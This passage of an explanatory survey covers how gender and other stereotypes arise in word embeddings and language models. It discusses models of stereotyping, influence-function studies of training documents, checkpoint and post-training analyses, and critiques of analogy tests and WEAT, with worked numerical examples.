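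Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to shared contexts. "Toronto" and "Melbourne" have similar vectors because both appear in similar sentences about cities, even if they seldom appear together. "Nurse" and "woman" may also appear near many of the same words. When the vectors have too few dimensions to reproduce every co-occurrence count, these shared contexts can bring the two words closer than their own co-occurrence justifies. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately.

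The experiment has two limitations. First, the figures for the text depend on constants that the researchers had to estimate. A wrong estimate would raise or lower all those figures by roughly the same proportion, so it could not explain why the figures grew for the stereotyped words but not for the random ones. It could, however, change the finding that the figures for the random words stayed level. Second, the stereotyped words came from analogies that already held in embeddings, so the sample may favour words with unusually gendered vectors.

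### The pull towards an exemplar

Abbasi and colleagues model stereotyping as a distortion of where people stand. Each person has a true position in a space of relevant features, and the recorded position may differ from it. They borrow from a theory in psychology on which people judge a group by comparing it with particular members they remember, called exemplars. In their model, the recorded position of everyone in the stereotyped group moves towards one exemplar:

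p' = (1 − α)p + αc

Here p is a person's true position, c is the exemplar's position and p' is the recorded position. The number α is the strength of the stereotyping and ranges from 0 to 1. At 0 nothing changes, and at 1 everyone in the stereotyped group gets the exemplar's features. Members of the majority group keep their true positions.

Suppose that the exemplar scores 9 for mathematics and 2 for sport, and that another member of the group scores 5 and 6. If α is 0.5, the second member's recorded scores are 7 and 4. Many stereotypes concern only some traits, so another version of the model applies the pull only to chosen features. If the stereotype is only about mathematics, the recorded scores are 7 and 6. Abbasi and colleagues show that the pull moves the group's average towards the exemplar. It also makes the group appear less varied than it is. At α = 0.5, two people who are 4 points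 apart in mathematics appear to be 2 points apart.

Abbasi and colleagues also show that this model and the representativeness model of Bordalo and colleagues share a general form, in which a stereotype multiplies some version of the true values by one quantity and adds another. For representativeness, the version to use is the logarithm. If beliefs about the comparison group stay accurate,

log(believed ratio) = (1 + ρ) × log(true ratio) − rescaling term

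where both ratios are representativeness ratios. In the earlier example with shares of 30% and 20%, the logarithm of the true ratio is about 0.41. At ρ = 1 it doubles to 0.81, and the rescaling term takes off 0.06. The remaining 0.75 corresponds to a believed share of about 42%, as before.

The models are less similar than their shared form suggests. The exemplar formula multiplies by a number below 1, which draws the members of a group together, while the representativeness formula multiplies by a number above 1, which pushes two groups apart. The rescaling term also depends on the group's true shares, so it isn't a fixed shift.

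The logarithmic version can also be compared with embeddings, which store log ratios too. If embeddings exaggerated in the way Bordalo and colleagues describe, every word's gender value would grow by about the same factor. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the average grew by a factor of about 1.8 for stereotyped words and 2.3 for gender-specific words but did not grow for the random words, so no single value of ρ fits their results.

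### Learning from distorted records

Abbasi and colleagues fed distorted versions of simulated records to three common kinds of learning algorithm. One of them, a naive Bayes classifier, which combines features as though they were independent, selected applicants for job interviews. Being good at mathematics improved an applicant's chances, and the simulated Asian applicants were more often good at it. As the researchers exaggerated this difference by raising ρ from 1 to 10, the classifier selected more Asian applicants and the same number of others.

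In the second simulation, a linear regression predicted an outcome as a weighted sum of features. The researchers moved an unprivileged group's features towards those of the exemplar, the person with the lowest outcome, and recalculated the group's outcomes from the new features. As α rose, the predictions for the group fell steadily, but the regression's weights stayed roughly the same. The disparity came from the inputs, so inspecting only the weights would not have revealed it. In a separate analysis, where the researchers moved the features but kept the outcomes fixed, the weights changed too.

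The remaining simulation used k-means clustering, which sorts points into a set number of clusters around central points. Before the distortion, each social group was split evenly between two clusters. A strong pull made k-means worse at recovering these clusters and left the two groups less evenly mixed within the clusters it produced. An existing method for producing balanced clusters restored the mix, but its clusters fitted the distorted data less closely than those from ordinary k-means.

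The true positions needed to repair such records are unavailable, so Abbasi and colleagues assume that the two groups' true averages are nearly equal. Suppose that the majority averages 50 and the minority's recorded average is 40. If the exemplar scored 20, α must be one-third, because two-thirds of 50 plus one-third of 20 is 40. If the exemplar scored 30, α must be one-half. The procedure tries each suitable member as the exemplar, chooses the one that requires the smallest α, and reverses the pull toward it. With an exemplar at 20, a recorded score of 40 becomes 50, and a recorded score of 30 becomes 35.

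This procedure largely removed the effects in the simulations, though it cannot recover the original shares when the exaggeration is so strong that the whole group appears to have the trait. The regression and clustering simulations favoured the procedure because their groups were alike before the distortion. If a 10-point gap were real, the procedure would still close it, introducing an error. Abbasi and colleagues accept that the assumption that groups are alike sometimes fails, as it does for the heights of men and women. They also point out that nobody has validated this exemplar formula in people, and that a stereotype may affect some members of a group, such as celebrities, less than others.

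### When the same pull is a correction

The employer in Phelps's model uses the same formula, with the group mean as c and 1 − r as α, where r is the reliability of the test. If the group mean is 50 and the reliability is 0.6, the employer gives an applicant who scores 70 an estimate of 62.

In Phelps's model, the 70 is a test score that partly reflects luck, and people in this group who score 70 have an average ability of 62. If the variance of ability is 90 and the variance of the error is 60, pulling scores toward the group average reduces the average squared error of the employer's estimates from 60 to 36. In the model of Abbasi and colleagues, the 70 is the person's true position, so 62 is wrong. Applying the same pull to everyone's true ability raises the average squared error from 0 to 14.4.

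Phelps's formula also leaves the group's mean unchanged, because it pulls people towards that mean, whereas the exemplar model shifts the mean if the exemplar isn't average. In Phelps's theory the pull weakens as tests improve, but in the exemplar model α doesn't depend on the quality of the information. Abbasi and colleagues say that economists treat stereotyping as a rational response to missing information, while they themselves treat it as a choice of representation that can distort outcomes.

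A learned representation could use averages to improve predictions in some cases and distort information in others. A model that has only a three-line summary of an applicant will usually predict better if it keeps its estimate near an average. If the estimate stays just as near the average after the model processes a detailed work history, the model is probably distorting that information.

### Simple rules that make group membership useful

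A decision-maker can also have full information and choose to ignore some of it. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) studies decision rules that do this to stay simple. In its model, an applicant's productivity depends on certain features and not on group membership. One group is disadvantaged, meaning that the ratio of its members to the other group's members falls steadily as productivity rises. A simple rule uses only some of the features, puts applicants who match on them into the same cell, and assigns everyone in a cell the cell's average productivity. Short decision trees and rules that use only a few variables work this way.

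One example is a college that stops using admissions essays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that applicants with the same grades are worth 70 to the college if their essay is strong and 50 if it is weak. The applicants come from two groups of equal size, and 60% of the advantaged group and 30% of the disadvantaged group write strong essays. A college that reads the essays gains nothing from knowing an applicant's group. If it stops reading them and ignores group membership, it has to rate all these applicants at 59. It can predict their worth more accurately by using group membership, rating advantaged applicants at 62 and disadvantaged ones at 56.

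Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that this incentive always appears when a rule ignores group membership and lumps together applicants of different productivity. Adding group membership to such a rule raises the average productivity of the people admitted at some admission rates and never lowers it. It also reduces the disadvantaged group's share of places at some rates and never increases it. They interpret Agan and Starr's results on laws that hide criminal records in the same way.

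Group membership can even predict an outcome better than any one of the features that determine it. In another of their examples, an applicant is qualified if they have at least two of three strengths. Each strength is present in 90% of one group and 10% of the other. A college admits half of all applicants but can check only one thing about each. If it checks for one of the strengths, 91% of the people it admits are qualified, compared with 97% if it checks group membership.

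A second theorem is that every simple rule has a more complex alternative that, at some admission rate, admits more productive applicants and more members of the disadvantaged group, and is never worse on either measure. The alternative may use group membership to help that group, for instance by ranking disadvantaged applicants with strong essays first. However, a more complex rule is not always an improvement. In one example, ranking all applicants by their exact productivity admits fewer disadvantaged applicants, at some admission rates, than a rule based on a single feature.

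Both theorems require the strong definition of disadvantage. In a counterexample, the disadvantaged group has lower average productivity overall (0.174 against 0.182), but higher average productivity both among applicants who have a certain feature and among those who lack it. A decision-maker who looks only at that feature then has a reason to favour the disadvantaged group.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan see stereotyping as a simplification because it treats distinguishable people as the same. They leave open whether their results extend to linear rules, which add up weighted features without sorting people into cells. Many programs that use embeddings rely on weighted sums, so the theorems do not directly cover those programs.

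### Few categories and small groups

*A Categorical Model of Cognition and Biased Decision Making* (Fryer and Jackson, 2008) models which people a decision-maker groups together when the number of categories is limited. The decision-maker sorts past experiences into a fixed number of categories, making the experiences in each as similar as possible, and predicts what a new person will be like from the average of the best-matching category.

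In their main example, an employer has dealt with 90 white workers and 10 Black workers. Half of each group is highly skilled, so there are four types of worker, but the employer has only three categories. Merging the two types of Black worker leaves ten people half a unit from their category's average, for a total error of 5. Merging the low-skilled workers of both races gives a total error of 9, and merging all the white workers gives 45. The employer therefore minimizes error by separating the white workers by skill and putting all the Black workers together. The employer then expects only middling skill from a highly skilled Black worker, even though the employer can see that worker's qualifications. In Phelps's theory, by contrast, the problem would disappear once the employer could see ability perfectly.

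The result requires race to be useful to the employer, since two categories would be enough if only skill mattered. Fryer and Jackson assume that race helps the employer predict how social encounters will go. With the numbers in the example, separating high skill from low skill would be better for the employer only if economic predictions mattered more than 1.8 times as much as social ones.

Research on face recognition offers some support for the idea. People usually recognise faces from their own ethnic group better than faces from others. In 1998, Li, Dunning and Malpass found that white basketball fans, who regularly watched a sport in which most professional players were Black, recognised Black faces as well as Black participants did. White people who did not follow basketball did worse. Fryer and Jackson regard such findings as consistent with their model but not as proof of it. Practice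 at telling faces apart could produce the same pattern without any limit on categories.

Skip-gram training is similar in that its vectors have limited room and it fits common pairs of words more closely than rare ones. But this does not mean that learned representations are always coarser for small groups. Fryer and Jackson's proof that a minority gets the coarser categories requires, among other conditions, nearly seven-eighths as many categories as there are types of people. They also give an example in which a type grows from 70 members to 90 and its members' distance from their category's average rises from 0.696 to 0.712, because the extra members change the best way to sort everyone else.

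### Telling the mechanisms apart

Even a researcher who knows an applicant's true ability cannot tell from a model's rating alone why the rating is wrong. Suppose the true ability is 70 and the model rates it at 62. An exemplar at 50 with α = 0.4 would produce this rating, and so would an exemplar at 30 with α = 0.2. An accurate employer with an unreliable test might also arrive at 62, as might a rule that ignored the applicant's best feature or a category that mixed strong and weak applicants.

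The true and recorded positions of several group members would give more information. If an exemplar is affecting the recorded positions, the amount by which the differences between members shrink gives α, and the shift in their average then gives the exemplar's position. Changing the test, the features or the categories would help to distinguish the other explanations. A better test should reduce the gap caused by poor information, restoring the ignored features should remove the reason to use group membership, and adding categories should let the decision-maker separate people it had grouped together. The exemplar's effect could remain after all three changes.

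The equations do not determine how strong these effects are in a real system, because the modeller assumes α, the ignored features and the number of categories. The derivation from PMI needs fewer such assumptions, but it takes the text as given. It explains why the vector for "nurse" leans towards "she" when the word appears more often near "she", but not why people write that way.

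## Studies of training text and training runs

The word counts behind the association between "nurse" and "she" come from many documents, and researchers can estimate how much each document contributed. With language models, researchers more often compare copies saved at different points in training, or models trained on different text.

### Which documents matter

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, defined a document's contribution to a stereotype as the difference its removal would make:

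contribution = score with the document − score without it

The researchers trained GloVe embeddings on 20 years of New York Times articles and on Simple English Wikipedia. GloVe learns from co-occurrence counts, much as word2vec does. Their main score came from an association test of whether science words lie closer to male words and arts words closer to female words.

Retraining the model without each document in turn would take far too long, so the researchers used an influence function, which estimates the result of retraining. Training ends where the slope of the error is zero. Removing a document changes the slope, and dividing the new slope by the curvature (how fast the slope itself changes) gives roughly how far the model would move before the slope is zero again.

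Suppose a model consists of one number, and training sets it to the average of ten values by minimising the sum of squared differences. The average is 5, and one value is 14. Without that value, the slope of the sum at 5 is 18. The curvature with all ten values is 20, so the model should move down by 18/20, or 0.9, to 4.1. Retraining would give 4. For embeddings, Brunet's team kept the calculation manageable by moving only the vectors of test words that occur in the document and holding the rest of the model fixed.

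The researchers checked the estimates by retraining. Removing one article changes the score by less than the random variation between two training runs, so they removed sets of up to 10,000 articles and retrained several times. The squared correlation between the estimated and actual changes was at least 0.985 in every set-up. Of the 40 sets chosen for a large estimated effect, 38 changed the score significantly when removed, compared with 2 of 36 random sets. The estimates were too small when a removal reversed the association, but they still ranked the sets correctly.

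Most articles had almost no effect. Many of the influential ones were predictable, such as obituaries of male scientists, which strengthened the association between men and science, and an article headed "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky", which weakened it. But some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms of them alongside gendered words, so simple counts of those words miss these articles. On Wikipedia, removing the ten documents that the influence function ranked highest lowered the score by 40%, compared with 4% for the ten that a PMI-based method ranked highest.

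Removing 0.07% of the New York Times articles reversed the association. This is partly due to a weakness in the test, so it doesn't necessarily mean that a few articles carried the newspaper's stereotypes about science. Many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists. The vector for a rare word depends on few sentences, so a handful of articles can change it enough to shift the average for its list.

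Influence functions are less reliable for language models than for GloVe. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern, and tested whether influence functions could pick out those sentences. The text the functions selected was relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or pattern. One likely reason is that GloVe's error is bowl-shaped for each word when everything else is fixed, whereas a language model's error usually violates the method's assumptions.

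### When a language model acquires its preferences

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined over 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Most came from OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families of language models with public checkpoints and training data. Using sentence pairs from CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, the researchers recorded how often a model gave the stereotyped sentence a higher probability than its counterpart, after adjusting for length.

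Most of the rise in the CrowS-Pairs score of OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, came early in pre-training. The score was 46.1% before training, 54.9% after 10,000 steps (about 0.5% of pre-training) and 58.1% after 130,000 steps (about 7%). It was 59.7% at the end of pre-training and the same after post-training.

The change in a model's score during training is better evidence of learning than whether the score is above or below 50%, because an untrained model can score far from 50%. Before any training, OLMo 2 1B scored 57% on the gender pairs and 21% on the religion pairs, presumably because of the sentences' wording and length. By the end of pre-training, its religion score had doubled to 43% but was still below 50%.

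The model's ability to predict ordinary text improved over the same period, and across checkpoints it correlated with the overall stereotype scores at between 0.80 and 0.96. Yahia and colleagues suggest that the model learns stereotypes and language from the same co-occurrence patterns. This is plausible, but any two quantities that rise quickly and then level off will be strongly correlated.

Their comparison with the training text is better evidence. One pair of sentences, for example, describes Italy as full of either "lazy" or "diligent" people. For each pair, the researchers measured the PMI of the group word with the stereotyped word and subtracted its PMI with the alternative. They calculated PMI from a sample of the model's own training text, counting two words as occurring together if they were up to 40 places apart. They then tested whether the model showed stronger stereotyped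 preferences on pairs with larger differences, adjusting for word frequency and sentence length.

There was no such correlation before training. In both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, the correlation was positive and significant on both sets of pairs from step 2,000 onwards. Step 2,000 is about 0.1% of the way through OLMo's pre-training and 1.4% of the way through Pythia's. The correlation then stayed fairly stable in OLMo, including through post-training.

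### What a correlation with the corpus can establish

The correlation was absent at the start of training, so it cannot be merely a side effect of how the test sentences are worded. The models' preferences came to follow their training text. But this does not show that the counted co-occurrences caused the preferences, because a corpus that often puts "Italy" near "lazy" probably also contains jokes and stories that convey the same stereotype in other words, and the model may have learned from those. Embeddings can pick up stereotypes in this way, as shown by the influential newspaper articles that contained no test words.

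Retraining experiments on facts suggest that co-occurrence is part of the cause. In studies that Sindlinger and colleagues review, models learned fewer facts about people or places after researchers removed or disguised mentions of those people or places in the training text. But models recalled some facts for which researchers had found no matching co-occurrence in the text, perhaps by inferring them from related facts.

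A rank correlation also does not measure amplification. If a model doubled the strength of every association in its corpus, the pairs would stay in the same order and the correlation would not change. The correlation does not show whether the associations are true, either.

### Random seeds and data recipes

A number called the seed determines the random choices made during training. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters that differed only in their seeds, and therefore in their starting values and the order of their training text. Overall scores were similar, ranging from 48.8% to 52.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 56.6% to 59.5% on StereoSet. Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

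The researchers conclude that overall scores can hide large differences between models. They may be right, but only 72 pairs are about physical appearance, so a difference of 19 points is 14 pairs. If a coin weighted 57 to 43 had decided each choice between sentences, the scores of ten models would typically have spanned about 18 points. So 72 pairs are probably too few to compare models, and the result is weak evidence that some seeds produce a model with stronger stereotypes about appearance.

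They also compared 25 models of about a billion parameters, each trained on a different data recipe (a mixture of sources and filters). The table shows how many percentage points the scores changed when the recipe changed. Dolma, Falcon+CC and DCLM-Baseline are large collections of text, all or most of it from the web.

| Change to the training data | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Reddit from Dolma | +0.12 | −0.57 |
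| Remove a set of instruction examples from Dolma | −0.89 | +0.43 |
| Keep the top 10% of Falcon+CC, as rated by a quality filter | +3.70 | +2.00 |
| Keep the top 10% of DCLM-Baseline, as rated by the same filter | −1.85 | +1.00 |
| Keep the top 3% of DCLM-Baseline, as rated by a filter for educational text | −7.15 | −1.95 |

Removing Reddit moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions. The same quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score for one collection and lowered it for another. Most of these changes are small compared with the uncertainty, because each CrowS-Pairs score has a margin of error of about 2.4 points and each recipe had only one model. The strict educational filter is an exception, since its effect on CrowS-Pairs was much larger than the differences between seeds. That filter changed the topics, style and sources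 of the text at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

An earlier paper, *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (Ali, Panda and colleagues, 2024), found that the effect of data depends on the kind of stereotype. The team trained twelve versions of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, one for each combination of four sizes (from 11 million to 110 million parameters) and three training sets (Wikipedia, a broad collection of web pages, and both together). As the models grew, the gap between "he" and "she" in sentences about occupations widened slightly with Wikipedia but narrowed with the web pages. The models' descriptions of groups such as Muslims and elderly people generally became more negative with size, and were most negative after training on the web pages.

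The two sources differed in ways that matched these results. Wikipedia had significantly more male pronouns near "professor" and "teacher", while the web pages had more negative sentences about most of the groups. A larger model probably learns more of whatever its source contains. But these models were small, and Ali and colleagues trained each for only 8,000 steps, so the trends may not hold for modern systems.

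### What post-training leaves in place

Yahia and colleagues used activation patching to find out whether post-training changes how a model represents a stereotype. This method requires three runs to test whether a particular activation affects the output.

1. In the clean run, the model reads both sentences of a pair, and the researchers record its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embedding of the group word, which makes it hard for the model to tell which group the sentence is about.
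3. In the patched run, they keep the noise but put back one clean activation, at one word and one layer.

In each run, they measure the model's preference as the average log probability per token (a word or piece of a word) of the stereotyped sentence minus that of its counterpart. The effect of the restored activation is then

share recovered = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A value of 1 means that restoring the activation recovers all of the lost preference, and 0 means that it recovers none. For gender stereotypes in OLMo 2 1B before post-training, the preference was 0.241 in the clean run and 0.145 in the corrupted run. Restoring the group word's activation at the first layer recovered 0.70 of the difference, raising the preference to about 0.212.

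The noise removed only 40% of the preference in this case, and between 29% and 85% across all the models and stereotypes. The rest may have remained because the noise did not hide the group completely. It may also have remained because the model gives "lazy" a higher probability than "diligent" whichever country the sentence names, which would not be a stereotype about Italians. The patching results apply only to the part of the preference that the noise removed.

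The researchers then took OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and exchanged activations between each model's versions from before and after post-training. At the group word in the first layer, an activation from the other version worked almost as well as the model's own. The share recovered differed by at most 0.024, and none of the differences was significant. The pattern of recovery across layers was also similar before and after post-training, differing by at most 0.17.

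Yahia and colleagues conclude that post-training preserves the stereotype representations a model acquired in pre-training, but their measurements suggest a less specific explanation. The two versions of each model had nearly identical weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts), with typical cosine similarities between 0.987 and 0.9999. An activation at the first layer also still mostly identifies the word itself. Restoring it gives the later layers information about which group the sentence mentions, and would probably work equally well for associations unrelated to stereotypes.

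The strength of the preferences is easier to interpret. Post-training did not significantly weaken the preference in any of the nine comparisons, which covered three models and three kinds of stereotype (gender, race and profession). It significantly strengthened the preference in three of them, by 8% for gender and 14% for profession in OLMo 2, and by 10% for profession in Qwen2.5. The researchers infer that effective debiasing has to happen during pre-training. This goes beyond their evidence, because they studied ordinary post-training and tested no method designed to remove stereotypes.

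### Why the generated text can still change

Studies of what models write have found much larger effects of post-training. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) had three versions of an earlier model, OLMo 7B, write about people in 220 occupations, and collected over three million responses. In the responses of the base model, which had only been pre-trained, women appeared even less often than in its training corpus. In farming, fishing and forestry, their share was about 16 percentage points lower. The version with the most post-training over-represented women in most occupations. Their share was about 47 points higher than in the corpus for computing and mathematics, but only about 10 points higher for construction.

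Part of the base model's amplification may arise because Thaler and colleagues kept only responses whose gendered words all belonged to one gender. Suppose each response had two gendered words, each with an independent 30% chance of being female. Then 9% of responses would have only female words and 49% only male words, so women's share of the responses kept would be 16% instead of 30%. The real distortion is probably smaller, since the gendered words in a response often refer to the same person.

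Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, through three stages of post-training. They asked it for stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying the workers' gender. The odds that a story's worker was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after training on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferences between answers, and 3.14 times after the final reinforcement learning stage, which rewards answers that a program can check.

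Such a shift can leave the stereotypes in place. If the base model made 20% of engineers and 60% of teachers women, multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise these shares to 44% and 82%, and teachers would still be women far more often than engineers. Gadhia and colleagues found that the base model's occupational stereotypes persisted. This helps to reconcile their results with the sentence-pair study, because comparing two sentences about a named group does not show which gender a model produces when none is specified. Some audits of hiring decisions have found a similar tilt towards women.

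The post-training data do not readily explain the shift. In OLMo 3's example answers, female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, and mentions of most of the 15 occupations were predominantly male. Thaler and colleagues suggest another mechanism for preference training. In their data, both the preferred and the rejected answers used more male than female words, but the imbalance was greater in the rejected ones, so a model that learns from the contrast could move towards women. This cannot explain the increase after training on example answers, which involves no rejected answers. Some of that first increase may come from a difference in prompts, since the base models had to continue a text while the later versions received instructions or questions. This difference does not affect the further rise from 2.31 to 3.14.

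### From the world to the text

A corpus is also an unreliable record of who does which jobs. Thaler and colleagues compared US labour statistics with Dolma, the roughly three-trillion-token corpus behind OLMo 7B, sampling up to 100,000 documents for each occupation. In sentences that mentioned an occupation, female words generally made up a smaller share of the gendered words than women did of the people in that occupation. Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones.

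People write more about men than about women. Fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women, according to research that Thaler and colleagues cite. A raw count of the gendered words near a job title mixes this general imbalance with the associations of the particular job. Suppose that 30% of all gendered words in a corpus are female, but 35% of those near "teacher" are. Teachers lean male by the raw count, but female by a ratio that adjusts for how common each gender's words are, such as the one behind PMI. Two studies of the same corpus can therefore disagree about which way a job leans and both be correct.

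Writers also tend to mention what is unusual and leave out what readers will assume. Suppose a hospital has 90 female nurses and 10 male ones, and a reporter writes "male nurse" for 5 of the men and "female nurse" for 3 of the women. Counting these labels would make it seem that most nurses are men. Pronouns are less affected, because English writers use "he" or "she" for most people they discuss at any length, whether or not their gender is surprising. Counts of pronouns and counts of labels can therefore err in opposite directions, so the error is unpredictable when a method adds them together, as many word lists do.

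A model that follows its corpus less closely may match the population better. The version of OLMo 7B fine-tuned only on example answers portrayed women in proportions nearer to the labour statistics than the base model did, although the base model followed the corpus more closely. After further training on preferences, the model gave women a larger share of most occupations than they have in either the corpus or the workforce.

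## Association tests on vectors

Brunet and colleagues scored their embeddings with a test that compares how close science and arts words lie to male and female words. The test is an intrinsic measure because it examines only the model's vectors. An extrinsic measure examines what a program does with the vectors, such as which applicants it selects. Researchers disagree about how well intrinsic tests work and whether they predict extrinsic results.

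### Analogies

Arithmetic on word vectors can solve analogies. To complete "man is to king as woman is to...", a program takes the vector for "king", subtracts "man", adds "woman" and finds the word whose vector is nearest to the result, which is often "queen". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi et al., 2016) reported that word2vec vectors trained on Google News also produced the analogy in its title.

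The five-word toy model from the first section behaves similarly. For "he is to engineer as she is to...", the arithmetic gives (2, 1, 2) − (3, 1, 1) + (1, 3, 1) = (0, 3, 2). The nearest word is "nurse", with a cosine similarity of 0.92.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also wrote a program that finds analogies without being given a starting word. It scores each pair of words x and y by

score = cosine similarity of (she − he) and (x − y)

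but gives a score of 0 to any pair more than 60 degrees apart, so that the two words are related in meaning. The results included "queen" and "king" but also "nurse" and "surgeon". Ten American crowd workers rated each of 150 such analogies. At least half of the workers judged 72 of the analogies appropriate to gender, and at least half judged 29 stereotyped.

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the usual software for analogies cannot return any of the words in the question. "He is to doctor as she is to..." therefore cannot produce "doctor", and the Google News vectors produce "nurse". Without this rule, the answer was "doctor", and the famous analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to..." produced "computer programmer". The program that searches for pairs has a similar restriction, because a word paired with itself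 always scores 0.

Without the rule against returning an input word, the software tends to complete "man is to king as woman is to..." with "king", and its accuracy on a standard set of analogies falls from 74% to 21%. The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is usually too small to move the result to a new word. The answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to...", whether "doctor" or "nurse", is therefore poor evidence of whether a model has the stereotype.

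Researchers also choose which analogies to try and which answers to report. Manzini and colleagues reported "servicemen" as the answer to "black is to homeless as caucasian is to...". When Nissim and colleagues reran the queries, "servicemen" ranked about 212th among the answers on average.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found better evidence in the positions of 327 occupations along the gender direction. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" lay furthest towards "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" furthest towards "he". These positions correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job was, and at 0.81 with the positions in GloVe vectors trained on web pages. The average cosine similarity between an occupation and the gender direction, ignoring its sign, was 0.08. Random directions in 300 dimensions would give about 0.05, so the typical occupation leaned only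 slightly towards either gender.

Gender can also affect how close two apparently neutral words are. "Receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football". When Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender direction from the vectors for "receptionist" and "softball", the similarity between them fell by 67%. A test that compares words only with "he" and "she" would miss such links.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

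The Implicit Association Test (IAT), which psychologists introduced in 1998, measures how quickly people sort words. In one round, participants press one key for flowers and pleasant words and another for insects and unpleasant words. In another, flowers share a key with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. People tend to be slower in that round, which psychologists take as a sign that participants associate flowers with pleasantness.

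Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the IAT to vectors by replacing reaction times with cosine similarities. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses two equally large sets of target words, X and Y, such as science words and arts words. It also uses two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as male words and female words. The association score of a target word w is

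s(w) = mean cosine similarity of w with A − mean cosine similarity of w with B

and the effect size is

d = (mean s over X − mean s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each set of targets has just two words.

| Target word | Mean similarity with male words | Mean similarity with female words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| physics | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
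| chemistry | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| poetry | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| dance | 0.18 | 0.26 | −0.08 |

The mean score is 0.06 for the science words and −0.02 for the arts words, a difference of 0.08. The standard deviation of all four scores is about 0.065, so d is about 1.23.

A permutation test then measures how often a random division of the target words would produce a larger difference. There are six ways to divide four words into two labelled pairs. One of these, "physics" and "poetry" against "chemistry" and "dance", gives a difference of 0.10, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. Even an effect that looks large is not statistically significant with so few words. With eight words in each set, there are 12,870 possible divisions.

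Caliskan and colleagues applied WEAT to GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, using word lists from earlier IAT studies. In *Social biases in word embeddings and their relation to human cognition*, Caliskan and Lewis compared the results with those from people.

| Targets | Attributes | d in people (IAT) | d in vectors (WEAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
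| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science, arts | Male, female | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental illness, physical illness | Temporary, permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young people's names, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

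All eight associations had the same direction in the vectors as in people, and all were statistically significant. Caliskan and colleagues also found significant effects in every test with word2vec vectors trained on news articles. The agreement with people is impressive because nobody had designed the word lists for vectors.

The sizes in the two columns are not comparable, though. The IAT figures depend on how much people's reaction times vary, and the WEAT figures depend on how much the words' associations vary. The WEAT effect size also cannot exceed 2, whereas the usual measure in psychology has no upper limit. So the figures for careers and families do not mean that web text is more stereotyped than people are. A positive effect size is also only relative. The arts words could be nearer to the male words than to the female words too, as long as the science words were more strongly so.

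The agreement could arise because people absorb stereotypes from language or because they write their own stereotypes into it. Caliskan and Lewis think the second explanation is almost certainly true but compatible with the first, which few researchers have tested directly.

### Two proofs against WEAT

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that WEAT can find a gender association in a word that has none in the training text. If a word is equally associated with "masculine" and "feminine" in the text, a perfectly fitted skip-gram vector for it has the same inner product with both of their vectors. WEAT divides each inner product by the lengths of the vectors, and the length of an attribute word's vector depends on how common the word is, so the two results can differ.

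Suppose the vector for "door" has a length of 2 and an inner product of 2 with the vectors for both attribute words, which have lengths of 4 and 5. The cosine similarities are 2/(2 × 4) = 0.25 and 2/(2 × 5) = 0.20, so "door" gets an association score of 0.05 although it is equally associated with both words. Such a word scores zero only if the attribute words are equally common. Comparing two sets of targets removes the error only if both sets are equally similar to the attributes.

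Differences in word frequency matter less in tests of gender than in some others, because the words in pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common in most large collections of text. Lists of pleasant and unpleasant words don't come in such pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, but their proof does not establish this, since a difference in frequency could also hide a real association.

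Their second proof concerns tests with one word in each set. The numerator of the effect size is then the difference between two scores, and the denominator is their standard deviation, which for two numbers is half the distance between them. The effect size is therefore always 2 or −2, however small the difference. For "dog" and "cat", with "womanly" and "manly" as attributes, a difference of 0.001 gives an effect size of 2.

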